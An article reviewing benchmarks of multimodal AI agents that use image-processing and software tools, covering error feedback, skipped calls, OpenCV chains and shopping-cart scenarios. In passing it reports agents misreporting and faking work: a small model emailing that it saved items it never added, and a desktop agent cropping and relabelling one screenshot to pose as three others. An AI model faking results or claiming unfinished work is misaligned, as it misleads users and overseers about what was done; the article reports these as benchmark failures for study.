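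Woo and colleagues then combined the note with guidance and tested the combination on two benchmarks. On ToolMaze, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, which scores the final state of a longer task, possibly because correcting a single step is not enough for a long task to succeed.

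*Feedback That Backfires* argues that clearer messages can't stop very small models from copying a failed call that is still in the history. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Grange and Glantz's model, which is more than twice as large as any in that study, did make fewer failed calls with clearer messages. Copying may also do less harm in their task, because a distance call made too early is correct once the boxes are ready, and the model then has to repeat it exactly.

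Naming the missing step doesn't guarantee that the model will take it. In a case from *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a text-based agent received the message "Start the engine before activating the cruise control" but tried to activate the cruise control again.

There is little evidence from other multimodal agents about how to word error messages, but two papers support returning errors to the model. *VICoT-Agent* (2025) describes a system for satellite and aerial images that passes raw error messages to its model. After one failed crop, the model inferred that the region had probably gone beyond the edge of the image, and the system relies on such inferences to adjust the next call. *VisGym* (2026) found that multimodal agents performed worse without feedback.

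### Calls that were never made

In the direction task, error messages could fix some mistakes but not others. With the fixed recipe and reference boxes, the model called at least one tool in 223 of 290 runs. In 198 of these, it called `relative_direction` before converting the boxes, received an error with an instruction to convert them, did so and called the tool again. This mistake added one call and usually did not affect the answer.

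In the other 67 runs, or 23%, the model answered directly from the video frames. One question asked whether a dresser would be to the left, right or back of someone standing by a wall picture and facing a radiator. The model reasoned that the radiator was on the far wall and the dresser off to the side, and answered "right", but the tool would have returned "left".

A simple formula separates the two problems. If $u$ is the share of runs that use tools, $s$ their accuracy, and $g$ the accuracy of a guess, overall accuracy is

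$$A = u\,s + (1-u)\,g$$

Here overall accuracy was $A = 0.80$, and the model used the tools a fraction $u = 0.77$ of the time. If its guesses the rest of the time were as accurate as the no-tool baseline, $g$ was about 0.26, so its accuracy with the tools, $s$, was about 0.96. Error messages can only improve $s$, and even perfect ones would raise overall accuracy to just 0.83. If the model used the tools every time and $s$ stayed the same, overall accuracy would reach about 0.96.

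A tool can return an error message only when a call fails. The message can identify the missing step because the failed call shows what the model was trying to do. If the model answers without calling a tool, there is no call to check, and the answer looks like any other.

Skipped calls are also common in larger tests with more tools. In Zhou and colleagues' system, fewer than 1% of calls returned an error for each of five models, but Qwen3-VL-8B used no tool on 28.9% of questions. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, used none on 25.3%, and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra used none on 2.6%. Another model, Kimi K3, reviewed 9,893 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures. It attributed 49% of failures on visual search and research tasks mainly to a missing tool call, and 75% of failures in counting and locating objects mainly to a wrong tool output, which also raises no error.

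Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, found the same pattern in map reading and visual search. They examined the mistakes that five Qwen3-VL models made on 300 cases GPT-5 had solved with tools. Skipped tool calls accounted for 38% to 72% of the errors, depending on the model, and badly formatted calls for less than 3%. The largest model skipped fewer calls, but 61% of its errors came from being misled by tool outputs. Using only cases that GPT-5 had solved with tools exaggerates the importance of tools.

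Skipping a tool call is sometimes the right choice. *CueClash* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on spatial relations, such as which object is taller or whether two objects touch. When tools were available, the model used them on half of the questions. It got 96% of the questions it answered without tools right and 77% of the others, presumably because it used tools on the harder questions. But a model may misjudge which questions are easy. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini used its image tools on only about 30% of counting questions about altered versions of familiar subjects. It mostly answered as if the subjects were unaltered.

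A stronger instruction in the prompt does not reliably make a model use its tools. Grange and Glantz's generic prompt already told the model to use the tools instead of guessing, but it still called none on 30% of direction questions. When *CueClash* required Opus 5.5 to use tools first, the share of questions on which it did so rose only from 50% to 55%, and accuracy did not improve.

Instructions about tool use can also be too blunt. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) studied text models that called tools too often by default. Prompts that discouraged tool calls also removed ones the models needed, and accuracy fell most on hard tasks.

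The surrounding program could also detect a problem and send the model a message when no tool has reported an error. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) did this for text-based agents when a tool returned a wrong result without an error. The added message raised success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Longer reasoning and a general warning about faulty tools did not work as well. The same approach could apply when a model skips a tool call. In Grange and Glantz's system, a program could reject any distance that did not come from the distance tool and ask the model to measure it. They did not test this rule, which would suit only questions that clearly need a particular tool.

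## Long chains of image operations

Grange and Glantz's measuring tools had to run in a fixed order, and a call made too early produced an error. Most image processing gives a model less guidance, because the model can rotate, blur or sharpen a photograph at any point, with almost any settings, and get a picture back whether or not the step made sense. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 680 problems of this kind. The best, Gemini 3.0 Pro, answered 51.2% correctly with tools and 44.4% without, while several open models did worse with tools than without.

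### Nine tasks and 32 operations

The benchmark's 32 tools come from OpenCV, a standard image-processing library. They change an image's geometry, enhance it, extract features such as edges and circles, or draw and measure shapes. They work on pixel values and, unlike ViperGPT's detector, can't detect a "person" or a "jacket", so the model has to turn the question into brightness thresholds, colour ranges and coordinates.

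Counting coins on a table, for example, might take five calls. The model converts the photograph to greyscale, blurs it to remove noise, applies a threshold that turns the coins white and the table black, erases leftover specks, and counts the connected white regions. Each call depends on the previous call's output. The benchmark's reference chains average 5.0 calls, nearly all to different tools, and the longest has ten. Gemini 3.0 Pro drafted these chains and researchers checked them by hand.

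The nine tasks form three tiers:

- **Perception enhancement:** reading degraded text, seeing through haze or darkness, and finding details in rotated or mirrored images.
- **Quantitative estimation:** measuring, counting and judging colours.
- **Compositional reasoning:** charts, geometry problems and spatial relations, which combine image operations with logical deduction.

Each model answered without tools and in two settings with tools. In the interface setting, it called the operations by name and supplied their arguments. In the code setting, it wrote Python with OpenCV, restricted to the same operations. In both settings, it had up to 20 rounds and received each result before choosing the next step, so every run with tools included execution feedback.

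Besides accuracy, Zhu and colleagues measured how often a model called any tool, how far its chains differed in length from the reference chains, and what share of its calls contributed to the answer:

$$\text{length error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lvert L_{G,i}-L_{T,i}\rvert, \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{\sum_i L_{e,i}}{\sum_i L_{T,i}}$$

For problem $i$, $L_{G,i}$ is the length of the reference chain, $L_{T,i}$ is the number of calls the model made, and $L_{e,i}$ is the number of those calls that contributed to the final output. The researchers identified the contributing calls by tracing back from the final output to the original image and keeping only the calls on that path.

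### Which models gained from tools

The table gives percentage accuracy for ten of the 19 models. The Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL do not produce the long reasoning that the Thinking versions do.

| Model | Direct answering | Code | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 44.4 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 46.5 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1 | 36.0 | 39.9 |
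| o3 | 31.9 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.2 | 34.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 36.3 | 33.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 30.3 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 30.7 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

Six of the seven proprietary models gained from tools in both settings. The seventh, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained with the interface but lost two points when it wrote code. Of the eight Qwen3-VL models, which are open and general-purpose, seven did worse with code than when they answered directly, and four did worse with the interface. The largest loss was 4.0 points, or 27 problems, so any one of these results could be chance, but the losses with code are fairly consistent across the models.

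All eight Qwen3-VL models did better with the interface than with code, so writing the code was probably part of their difficulty. Reasoning at length also seems to help with tools. At each of the four model sizes, the Thinking version's results with the interface compared more favorably with its direct answers than the Instruct version's did.

The choice of model mattered more than the tools. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 46.5% without tools, higher than any model outside the Gemini 3.0 family scored with them.

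### Turning a picture, and counting what is in it

Zhu and colleagues report that tools helped most on tasks where coarse operations were enough, and had mixed results on tasks that needed precise estimates. The next table gives the average change in performance when the seven proprietary models wrote code instead of answering directly.

| Task | Problems | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
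| Reading degraded text | 50 | +8.3 |
| Details in rotated or mirrored images | 45 | +6.7 |
| Haze and darkness | 50 | +0.6 |
| Measurement | 105 | +3.9 |
| Counting | 85 | −1.8 |
| Colour | 90 | +5.2 |
| Charts | 100 | +7.4 |
| Geometry problems | 110 | +5.3 |
| Spatial relations | 45 | +6.7 |

Rotation is easy to get right because it has one setting, and the model can usually detect whether the result is upright. Contrast doesn't have to be perfect, because the model reads the enhanced text itself, which only has to be legible.

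Counting with these tools depends much more on the settings. Suppose ten coins are on a table and two of them touch. The program counts the touching pair as one white region and returns nine. If the threshold is slightly too low, it also counts three bright scratches on the table and returns twelve. The model gets no error message, only a wrong number that looks exact, even though it could have counted the coins directly from the image.

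Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on counting fell from 49.4% to 37.6% with code, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 42.4% to 36.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 25.9% to 40.0%, perhaps because its accuracy without code was so low that few correct answers could become wrong.

On measurement, GPT-5.2 rose from 35.2% to 50.5% with code, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.0% to 35.2%, so code did not lower scores in general. Coarse operations were not always enough either, since the average score barely changed on hazy and dark images.

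Zhu and colleagues also conclude that a model needs good unaided perception to use tools well, citing Gemini 3.0 Pro's 17.8-point gain on spatial relations when it used the interface. Their own results make this doubtful as a general rule. GPT-4o had the lowest direct score of the proprietary models, yet it gained 24.4 points on the same task with code and had the largest overall gain of any model. Models with better perception clearly reach higher final scores, but they don't necessarily gain more from tools.

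### Many calls but short chains

The behaviour figures come from the interface setting. The numbers of calls and tools are averages per problem, and the last column is the gain over direct answering in percentage points. DeepEyes is a small open model trained to use visual tools.

| Model | Calls | Different tools | Contributing calls | Efficiency | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 17% | +4.7 |
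| o3 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 17% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 37% | +6.6 |
| o4-mini | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 29% | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 61% | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 69% | +2.9 |
| DeepEyes | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 64% | +2.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 63% | +4.3 |

GPT-5.2 averaged 13.2 calls per problem, of which 2.2 contributed to the answer. No other model in the table averaged more contributing calls, although the reference chains average five calls. A model's average number of calls can hide errors on individual problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 5.0 calls, the same as the references, but it made far too many on some problems and too few on others. Its length error was 3.9, while a model that never called a tool would have a length error of 5.0.

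Gemini 3.0 Flash usually stopped after one or two calls on problems whose reference chains had four to six. On colour and measurement problems it mostly made a single call. Zhu and colleagues see this as a failure to plan far enough ahead, and they found that Flash's longer chains had above-average accuracy. But Flash may have made longer chains on problems that suited the tools. It also scored almost as well as Gemini 3.0 Pro with far fewer calls, so some reference steps may be unnecessary for a model that can interpret a noisy colour photograph without first converting it to grey.

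Because models so seldom completed a five-step chain, the benchmark is a poor test of the chain-reliability calculation in the first section. It mostly shows that models avoid long chains and provides much less evidence about how often they fail partway through one.

A few tools also accounted for a large share of calls by the Gemini and GPT models: zooming in, filtering by colour range, rotating, adjusting the histogram and counting connected regions. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because the models' training emphasised simple, common operations. Another possible reason is that a model can use a zoomed or rotated picture immediately, while the output of an edge detector usually needs several more steps before it helps answer a question.

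It is hard to tell whether GPT-5.2's eleven other calls per problem were wasted. Zhu and colleagues describe such behaviour as inefficient trial and error, but nobody can know the right threshold for a photograph in advance, and people who use OpenCV also try several values. If a model tries three thresholds and continues from the best one, the efficiency measure counts the other two as non-contributing, even though the model found the best one by comparing all three.

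The eight models show no clear relation between the number of calls and the gain. GPT-4o gained about twice as much as GPT-5.2 with about a sixth of the calls, but the models differ in too many other ways to show whether the number of calls affects the gain. Testing that would require capping GPT-5.2's calls. The evidence from Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, a benchmark in which models have to crop, edit or enhance images, is similarly indirect. On VTB, o3 made more calls than GPT-5 but scored lower. Removing the tools lowered GPT-5's score and slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

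Trial and error can work only if the model recognises a good result. On VisualToolBench, perception errors accounted for 70% to 82% of failures, so this requirement is a serious limit.

### Two failures without an error message

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the main ways in which models misused the tools with two examples.

In one case, the model chose tools that draw circles and lines, although the problem required locating objects already in the image. It also took the coordinates from its own incorrect impression of the image. A suitable chain would have extracted the coordinates first, for instance with the tools that detect circles and lines, then drawn on the image to check them.

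Both drawing calls ran normally because a line between two wrong points is still valid. The returned picture showed the model's guess drawn over the scene, which added no new evidence. The guess could now be mistaken for a measurement, and the model went on to give a speculative answer.

In the other example, the model used a reasonable tool but accepted its output after a superficial look, without comparing it with the original image, and missed the correct target. The default prompt included an instruction to analyse each tool's output carefully and decide whether further adjustments were needed. This instruction did not ensure a real check, and neither did the announced second looks in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

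Two examples can't show how common these failures are. The closest evidence is Zhou and colleagues' review of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures with OpenVLHarness, which uses learned detectors instead of OpenCV operations. Wrong tool outputs caused most of the model's counting and locating failures, and these outputs typically came from missed or merged objects in pictures with more than 25 objects. Trusting tools too little was a minor problem, at least for this model. Only 3% to 8% of failures in each type of task occurred because the output was unusable or the model ignored a correct one.

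### How much the prompt mattered

Zhu and colleagues tested three models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Qwen3-VL-30B and DeepEyes, under four conditions:

1. Direct answering.
2. Tools with a weak prompt, a single sentence describing the model as an assistant that solves visual problems with image-processing tools.
3. Tools with a strong prompt, the default in the main experiments. It told the model to describe the image and identify what needed clarifying, apply one tool, review the result, and repeat until it had enough information.
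4. The strong prompt plus the correct tools for the problem.

Accuracy rose slightly from direct answering to the weak prompt, and again from the weak prompt to the strong one. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 46.5% when answering directly and about 50.7% with the strong prompt. Its weak-prompt score lay between the two, so the better instructions could have added at most 4.3 points, and some of that gain must have come from having tools at all. For DeepEyes, the better instructions could have added at most 2.8 points.

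These effects are small compared with the nearly 14 points that hand-written examples added to ViperGPT's score on RefCOCO. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks and scores differ, and because examples can convey much more than general instructions. Still, it suggests that newer models no longer need much explanation of how to work with tools, though they may need specific information about the task.

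The fourth condition supplied such information, but the gains remained limited for Gemini and Qwen and were marginal for DeepEyes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that knowing the right tools is not enough, because the models cannot work out the logic of a multi-step chain.

The experiment's prompt suggests a different explanation, because it gave the model the whole reference trajectory as well as the tool names, with a note that the model could follow it. The model therefore had little left to plan, but it still had to choose suitable settings for the image, interpret each result and read off the answer. If models fail even with a plan, these steps probably account for much of the remaining loss. However, the experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models followed the trajectory.

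A blunter instruction also had little effect on accuracy in *OWLViz* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a test with everyday questions about difficult photographs. The researchers' agent, DynaSaur, often answered without using any vision tool, so they told it to use at least one before answering. In a sample of 100 questions, references to a text-reading tool in its code rose from 34 to 262, and the agent used a wider range of tools, but accuracy rose only from 9% to 11%. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but results from newer models also show that a prompt can change how often a model uses tools without making its answers much better.

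### The same model in a different system

Open models can still benefit from tools despite these losses. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 22 visual benchmarks without training it. It averaged 34.2% without tools, 31.8% with the OctoTools system, 30.5% with Visual Sketchpad, and 45.4% with OpenVLHarness.

They then added the parts of their system one at a time. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's average scores on the benchmarks used for this test.

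| Version | Counting and locating | General questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 27.5 | 58.0 | 37.1 |
| Basic access to tools | 41.7 | 52.4 | 40.8 |
| + full descriptions and readable outputs | 46.7 | 56.1 | 44.2 |
| + memory for data and text | 47.3 | 57.5 | 44.9 |
| Full system, with memory for images | – | 59.8 | 47.1 |

Basic tool access helped greatly with finding objects but lowered accuracy on general questions by more than five points, a loss that only the full system recovered.

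A readable output is, for example, a photograph with each detected object outlined and labelled, instead of the long string of numbers that encodes the outlines. The memory keeps the numbers as well. Suppose the model has to find the average depth of each cabinet in a room. One tool outlines the cabinets, another estimates the distance to every pixel, and both results stay in memory under short names. The model can then request a program that combines them by name, without copying out thousands of values. This removes one source of mistakes between steps in a long chain, but it doesn't help if the detector outlined the wrong object.

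Extra computation does not explain the gains. Without tools, raising GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score only from 44.3% to 48.0%. With OpenVLHarness, it scored 56.5% at medium effort, for less than a third of the cost of its best result without tools. Tools alone were not enough either. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which also lets the model write and run code, scored 43.8% with Luna at medium effort, two points below direct answering. At the lowest effort, OpenVLHarness also lowered Luna's score on spatial questions, from 56.5% to 54.5%.

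The counting results are also quite different from those in VTC-Bench. On CountQA, a benchmark of counting questions, OpenVLHarness raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 32.0% to 48.6% and GPT-6 Luna from 55.2% to 67.0%. A learned detector can find a "coin" by name without a brightness threshold, which may explain much of the difference. Because of this, and because Zhou and colleagues did not test OpenCV operations, it is hard to know how much those operations would benefit from better outputs and memory.

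### Later models and harder tasks

The VTC-Bench results are from March 2026, before the GPT-6 models, so 51.2% is no longer a good guide to what the best systems can do. *OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports later scores for some open models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 34.9% when answering directly, and 45.2% with tools after training for visual tool use. Small differences between the two papers mean little, since Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct scored 30.7% without tools in one and 28.2% in the other.

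Xiang and colleagues also gave untrained models the same visual tools on their own benchmark. The stronger models gained the most. Kimi K2.6 rose from 33.1% to 47.6%, GPT-5.5 from 41.9% to 49.0% and Qwen3.5-27B from 38.8% to 43.8%, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 33.3% to 32.1%. The small model's loss is stronger evidence than the large models' gains because the benchmark favours tools. The researchers kept a chart or table question only if tools had clearly helped at least one of three strong models.

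GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than any in Zhu and colleagues' test, improved on all 22 OpenVLHarness benchmarks, and its average rose from 60.3% to 70.2%. The accuracy loss from using tools therefore seems to come from weaker models and poorly matched systems, not from prompt-based tool use itself.

Even so, long visual tasks remain hard. Su, Gao and colleagues (2026) built AgentVista from realistic problems, such as troubleshooting a device by matching a photograph of its wiring to a schematic and confirming the repair in online documentation. Gemini 3 Pro with tools solved 27.3% of them. *VisSearch-Bench* (2026) has 204 tasks in which an agent must search the web and keep track of many images. Search improved results, but the best of 16 models fully solved only 26.5% of the tasks. On tasks that involved a whole set of objects, agents often got some of the objects right but failed to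 combine the findings into a complete answer.

*Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) tests planning from images more directly. Each puzzle consists of one to three line drawings, with no explanation of the rule for solving it and no feedback on whether a partial solution is right. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort solved 26.7%, and five of the eight models tested solved less than 1%. The paper contrasts these results with agents' success on long coding tasks, where they have written specifications and can run their work to check it. It concludes that the main difficulty is discovering the rule from the images rather than carrying out many steps. VTC-Bench differs in that the question states the goal and a reference trajectory can supply the method. On both benchmarks, though, the models had trouble getting reliable information from the picture, and longer plans or more calls do not by themselves provide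 it.

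## Many tools, many images and changing requests

In VTC-Bench, the question stays the same while the model works on the image. A phone assistant, by contrast, may receive several photographs during a conversation, have to choose among hundreds of functions, and learn halfway through that the user wants something else. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tested 12 models on 258 such scenarios, with 511 tools. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, succeeded in 48.8% of the scenarios. About half of the strong models' failures came from wrong information in an otherwise correct workflow, mostly because the model misread an image, and the tools can seldom detect such a mistake.

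### From a product photograph to a shopping cart

In one scenario, the model has to read numbers from product pictures, calculate how many items to order and add those items to an online shopping cart. The user changes the plan partway through. The details below are invented to show the steps.

The user needs 40 candles and sends a picture of a box. The model reads on the box that it holds 12 candles and calculates that four boxes are enough. Because it does not start with a list of all 511 tools, it searches the tools' documentation by keyword for the shop's functions, reads which arguments they need, and writes a few lines of Python that find the product and add four boxes to the cart. The call to add them creates an entry in the shop's database and returns a success message. The user then sends a picture of some lanterns and asks for those instead. The model has to read the new picture,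 remove the candles and add the right number of lanterns. At the end, a program compares the cart with the expected one.

The scenarios have three to six images and two to five rounds of requests. GPT-5.4 plays the user from a script and cannot see the images. To check that each scenario was solvable, Ma and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus attempt it with the expected outcome in its prompt, and experts reviewed the result. They discarded 42 of 300 scenarios at this stage and corrected about 50.

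### What counts as success

One measure compares the changes in the database with the expected changes and gives partial credit. The main measure, the success rate, is stricter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet receives the whole conversation, the tool calls, the database changes and the images, and passes a run only if it meets five conditions:

- The model carried out the main action.
- It got every requested detail right.
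- It used the tools validly.
- It caused no unintended changes.
- Its information was accurate.

The two measures can differ a lot. About half of the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 Opus runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for the database still failed. A note can be almost entirely correct but useless for making a call if one digit of the phone number is wrong.

Three experts graded 100 runs to check the judge, and its verdict matched their majority in 86. It passed two runs that the experts failed and failed 12 that they passed, so the published success rates are probably too low. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash as the judge and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5-397B. The ranking of the models hardly changed between judges, but whether the best model fails more than half the time depends on the judge.

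### Scores and reasoning effort

The table shows most of the results. Steps are the average number per scenario, including the simulated user's, with a limit of 100.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Database score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.8 | 0.848 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 0.847 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 41.5 | 0.865 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 36.1 | 0.811 | 27.6 |
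| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | 29.1 | 0.794 | 27.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 41.5 | 0.817 | 48.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 35.3 | 0.793 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 34.9 | 0.792 | 46.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.7 | 0.817 | 50.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 19.0 | 0.693 | 53.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 11.6 | 0.641 | 54.5 |

Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 12.4 points and roughly doubled its token use. More steps did not mean more success, as the smallest Qwen model took the most steps but spent many of them in unproductive loops.

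Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by only two scenarios. Ma and colleagues also point out that using Opus to check solvability may have favoured Claude models, since a scenario that Opus could not solve even with the answer was more likely to be dropped. All of these models came out before the GPT-6 models, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now, though the causes of failure may have changed less.

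### Image timing and changes of mind

Success was about 20 points lower when the user sent all the images in the first message than when they arrived over several rounds. If all the images come first, a later request may refer to one sent dozens of tool calls earlier. The model can use an image immediately when it arrives with the request about it. Ma and colleagues conclude that models have trouble keeping several images in working memory.

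That is plausible, but they compared different scenarios instead of changing the timing within the same ones. The program that generated the scenarios chose each one's timing from the options that suited its group of images, and different groups may have led to different kinds of task. Combining or filtering information from several images was nearly twice as hard for Claude 4.5 Opus as following a chain of lookups from single images. If more of the harder tasks came with all their images at the start, some of the 20 points would be due to task difficulty instead of timing. Success also fell for Qwen, Claude and GPT-5.4 as the number of images rose, but stayed fairly stable for Kimi 2.6.

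Scenarios in which the user changed the goal had the highest success rate. The judge's criteria for these scenarios covered only what had to happen after the change, so there was less to get wrong. The simulated user was also instructed to ask the model to delete anything it had created for the old goal before announcing the new one. Real users may forget to do that, so the benchmark does not measure how well a model cleans up unprompted. Scenarios where the model had to find and edit existing entries instead of creating new ones were harder.

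Success also varied with the type of image. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 55.4% of scenarios with documents, charts or tables, 37.2% of those with software screenshots, and 33.8% of those with photographs containing little text. These groups overlap because a scenario can include several types of image.

### Tool-set size and calling interface

Ma and colleagues tested whether 511 tools were too many by repackaging the same functions as 276, 165 and 30 tools. Success rates varied little and showed no clear trend. GPT-5.4 needed fewer steps with fewer tools, but Qwen 3.5-397B took the most steps with the 30 large tools, 61.4 compared with 50.4 for the full set.

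Finding the right tools was not the main difficulty for strong models either. Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each found about 87% of the tools on a scenario's reference path and called about 81%, yet their success rates were 15 points apart. The weaker GLM 4.6V found only 70%, so better search might help it. These results apply to models that search for tools and keep only a limited set active, so they don't show that a developer could safely put 511 tool descriptions into one prompt.

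The effect of the calling format varied by model. Compared with structured calls, writing Python raised the success rate of Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 7.7 points and Qwen 3.5-397B by 6.6. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, and Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. The structured format also included a tool for running code, so the two formats differed less than it sounds. In *m&m's*, nearly every model from 2023 and 2024 had more trouble producing executable code than executable JSON, a problem that newer models seem to have largely overcome.

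The rest of the program around the model can matter more than the format. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 114 long tasks on a Linux desktop and ran the two strongest in four agent programs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. Testing each model only in the other company's program would have made both look poor at these tasks.

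### Misread images in correct workflows

Ma and colleagues sorted each failed run by which of the five conditions it missed. They counted a task failure, which mostly means bad planning, if the model did not carry out the main action, and a factual error if it carried out the action with inaccurate information. The remaining runs left out a requested detail or made an unwanted change. The table gives each type's share of a model's failures.

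| Model | Failures | Factual error (%) | Task failure (%) | Missing detail (%) | Unwanted change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 132 | 53.0 | 23.5 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 50.3 | 23.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 151 | 49.0 | 33.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 167 | 50.9 | 31.7 | 7.2 | 10.2 |

Of Claude 4.5 Opus's 70 factual errors, 29 were misidentified objects and 16 were mistakes in reading fine text. In one case, the model had to copy a part number from a screenshot of chip-design software into a note. It found the right functions, checked the project directory and created the note, but it wrote `xc7z0p-ffvd970-1-e` where the screenshot had `xcku3p-ffva676-1-e`. The function that creates notes returned a success message, and the model never compared the note with the screenshot.

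The success message was accurate because the note existed. A note can contain any text, so the function accepted this one. A shopping cart would also accept three boxes of candles instead of four, so if the model in the earlier example had read 12 as 15, it would have ordered too few without any warning. In such cases, the chance $d$ of noticing the error, as defined in the first section, depends almost entirely on whether the model rereads the picture and gets a different result. VISCO showed how often models miss their own perception errors.

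A lookup can expose some misreadings. If the model searches for a misread name, the search will probably return nothing, which gives the model a reason to look at the image again. This may be part of why Claude 4.5 Opus did best on chains of lookups, although Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the other tasks requiring the model to combine several images.

The simulated user could not help because it could not see the images and was instructed never to provide information from them. A person who had sent the screenshot might have noticed the wrong part number.

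The prompt may also have contributed to the errors. It instructed the model to examine each image carefully, but not to use tools to fetch an attached image again. If text was too small to read easily, the model was to make its best attempt and proceed without asking for a clearer picture. It was also not to claim success until the execution results confirmed it, which they did in the part-number case. The model had tools for cropping and enhancing images, but these instructions might well have discouraged it from using them. Ma and colleagues did not test a prompt that told models to enlarge small text and read it twice, so it is hard to know how many of the errors would have remained if the models had checked the text more carefully.

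"Factual error" also covers more than misread images. The judge checked information against tool results and the database as well as the pictures, so a wrong calculation could count as one. A run with both wrong information and a missing detail was also counted as a factual error. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about vision is based on sorting the judge's verdicts, and that a cleaner test would compare scenarios with and without visual inputs. If every factual error had been the only fault in its run, correcting them all would have raised Claude 4.5 Opus from 48.8% to 76%.

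### From planning errors to reading errors

Smaller models more often failed to carry out the task at all. These task failures made up 51% of all failures for Qwen 3.5-4B, 30% for Qwen 3.5-27B and 23.5% for Claude 4.5 Opus. For Qwen 3.5-27B, factual errors were the largest group, at 51%. Ma and colleagues describe this as a shift from planning to visual precision as models grow.

Qwen 3.5-9B showed the earlier kind of failure. It correctly identified three products for small children in the pictures but never called the functions to add them to the cart or wish list. It then sent an email saying it had saved them, while both lists were empty. This error also raised no message, because no call failed. A program could have caught it by comparing the email with the database, without looking at any picture, but no such check is available for the part number.

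The percentages can give the impression that larger models read images worse. Converting them to numbers of scenarios shows otherwise:

| Model | Task failures | Main action completed | Factual errors | Factual errors per completed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | about 116 | about 142 | – | – |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | about 50 | about 208 | about 86 | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31 | 227 | 70 | 31% |

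Claude 4.5 Opus made fewer factual errors than the 27B model, even though it completed the main action more often and so had more chances to make them. Reading errors make up a larger share of failures mainly because planning errors fell faster.

Size alone also doesn't explain the shift beyond 27B. Kimi 2.6, with more than a trillion parameters, and Qwen 3.5-397B both had a higher share of task failures than Qwen 3.5-27B. The further drop in Claude 4.5 Opus could equally come from its training or its size. The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that once a model can usually complete the workflow, most of the remaining errors are wrong information, which ordinary execution feedback rarely exposes.

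### Desktop tasks, where few failures were visual

Li and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about desktop work. In 1,735 failed WeaveBench runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, visual perception errors accounted for less than 4% of failures. Every WeaveBench task requires both the graphical interface and the command line or code. For example, an agent may have to find a fault on a monitoring dashboard, edit a configuration file and check the dashboard again. The best runs used a median of 76 tool calls.

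| Type of failure | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts and fabrication | 35.2 | Asked for screenshots of three chart panels, the agent took one, then cropped and relabelled it to make the other two |
| Lack of discipline over a long run | 30.4 | The agent stopped with four of six required items missing and about 160 steps left |
| Reasoning and planning | about 21 | The agent raised a server's memory limit without checking what was using the memory |
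| Tool use and execution | about 10 | A program the task needed was missing and the agent could not install it |
| Visual perception | under 4 | The agent read a pinball score of 182,170 as 182,470 |

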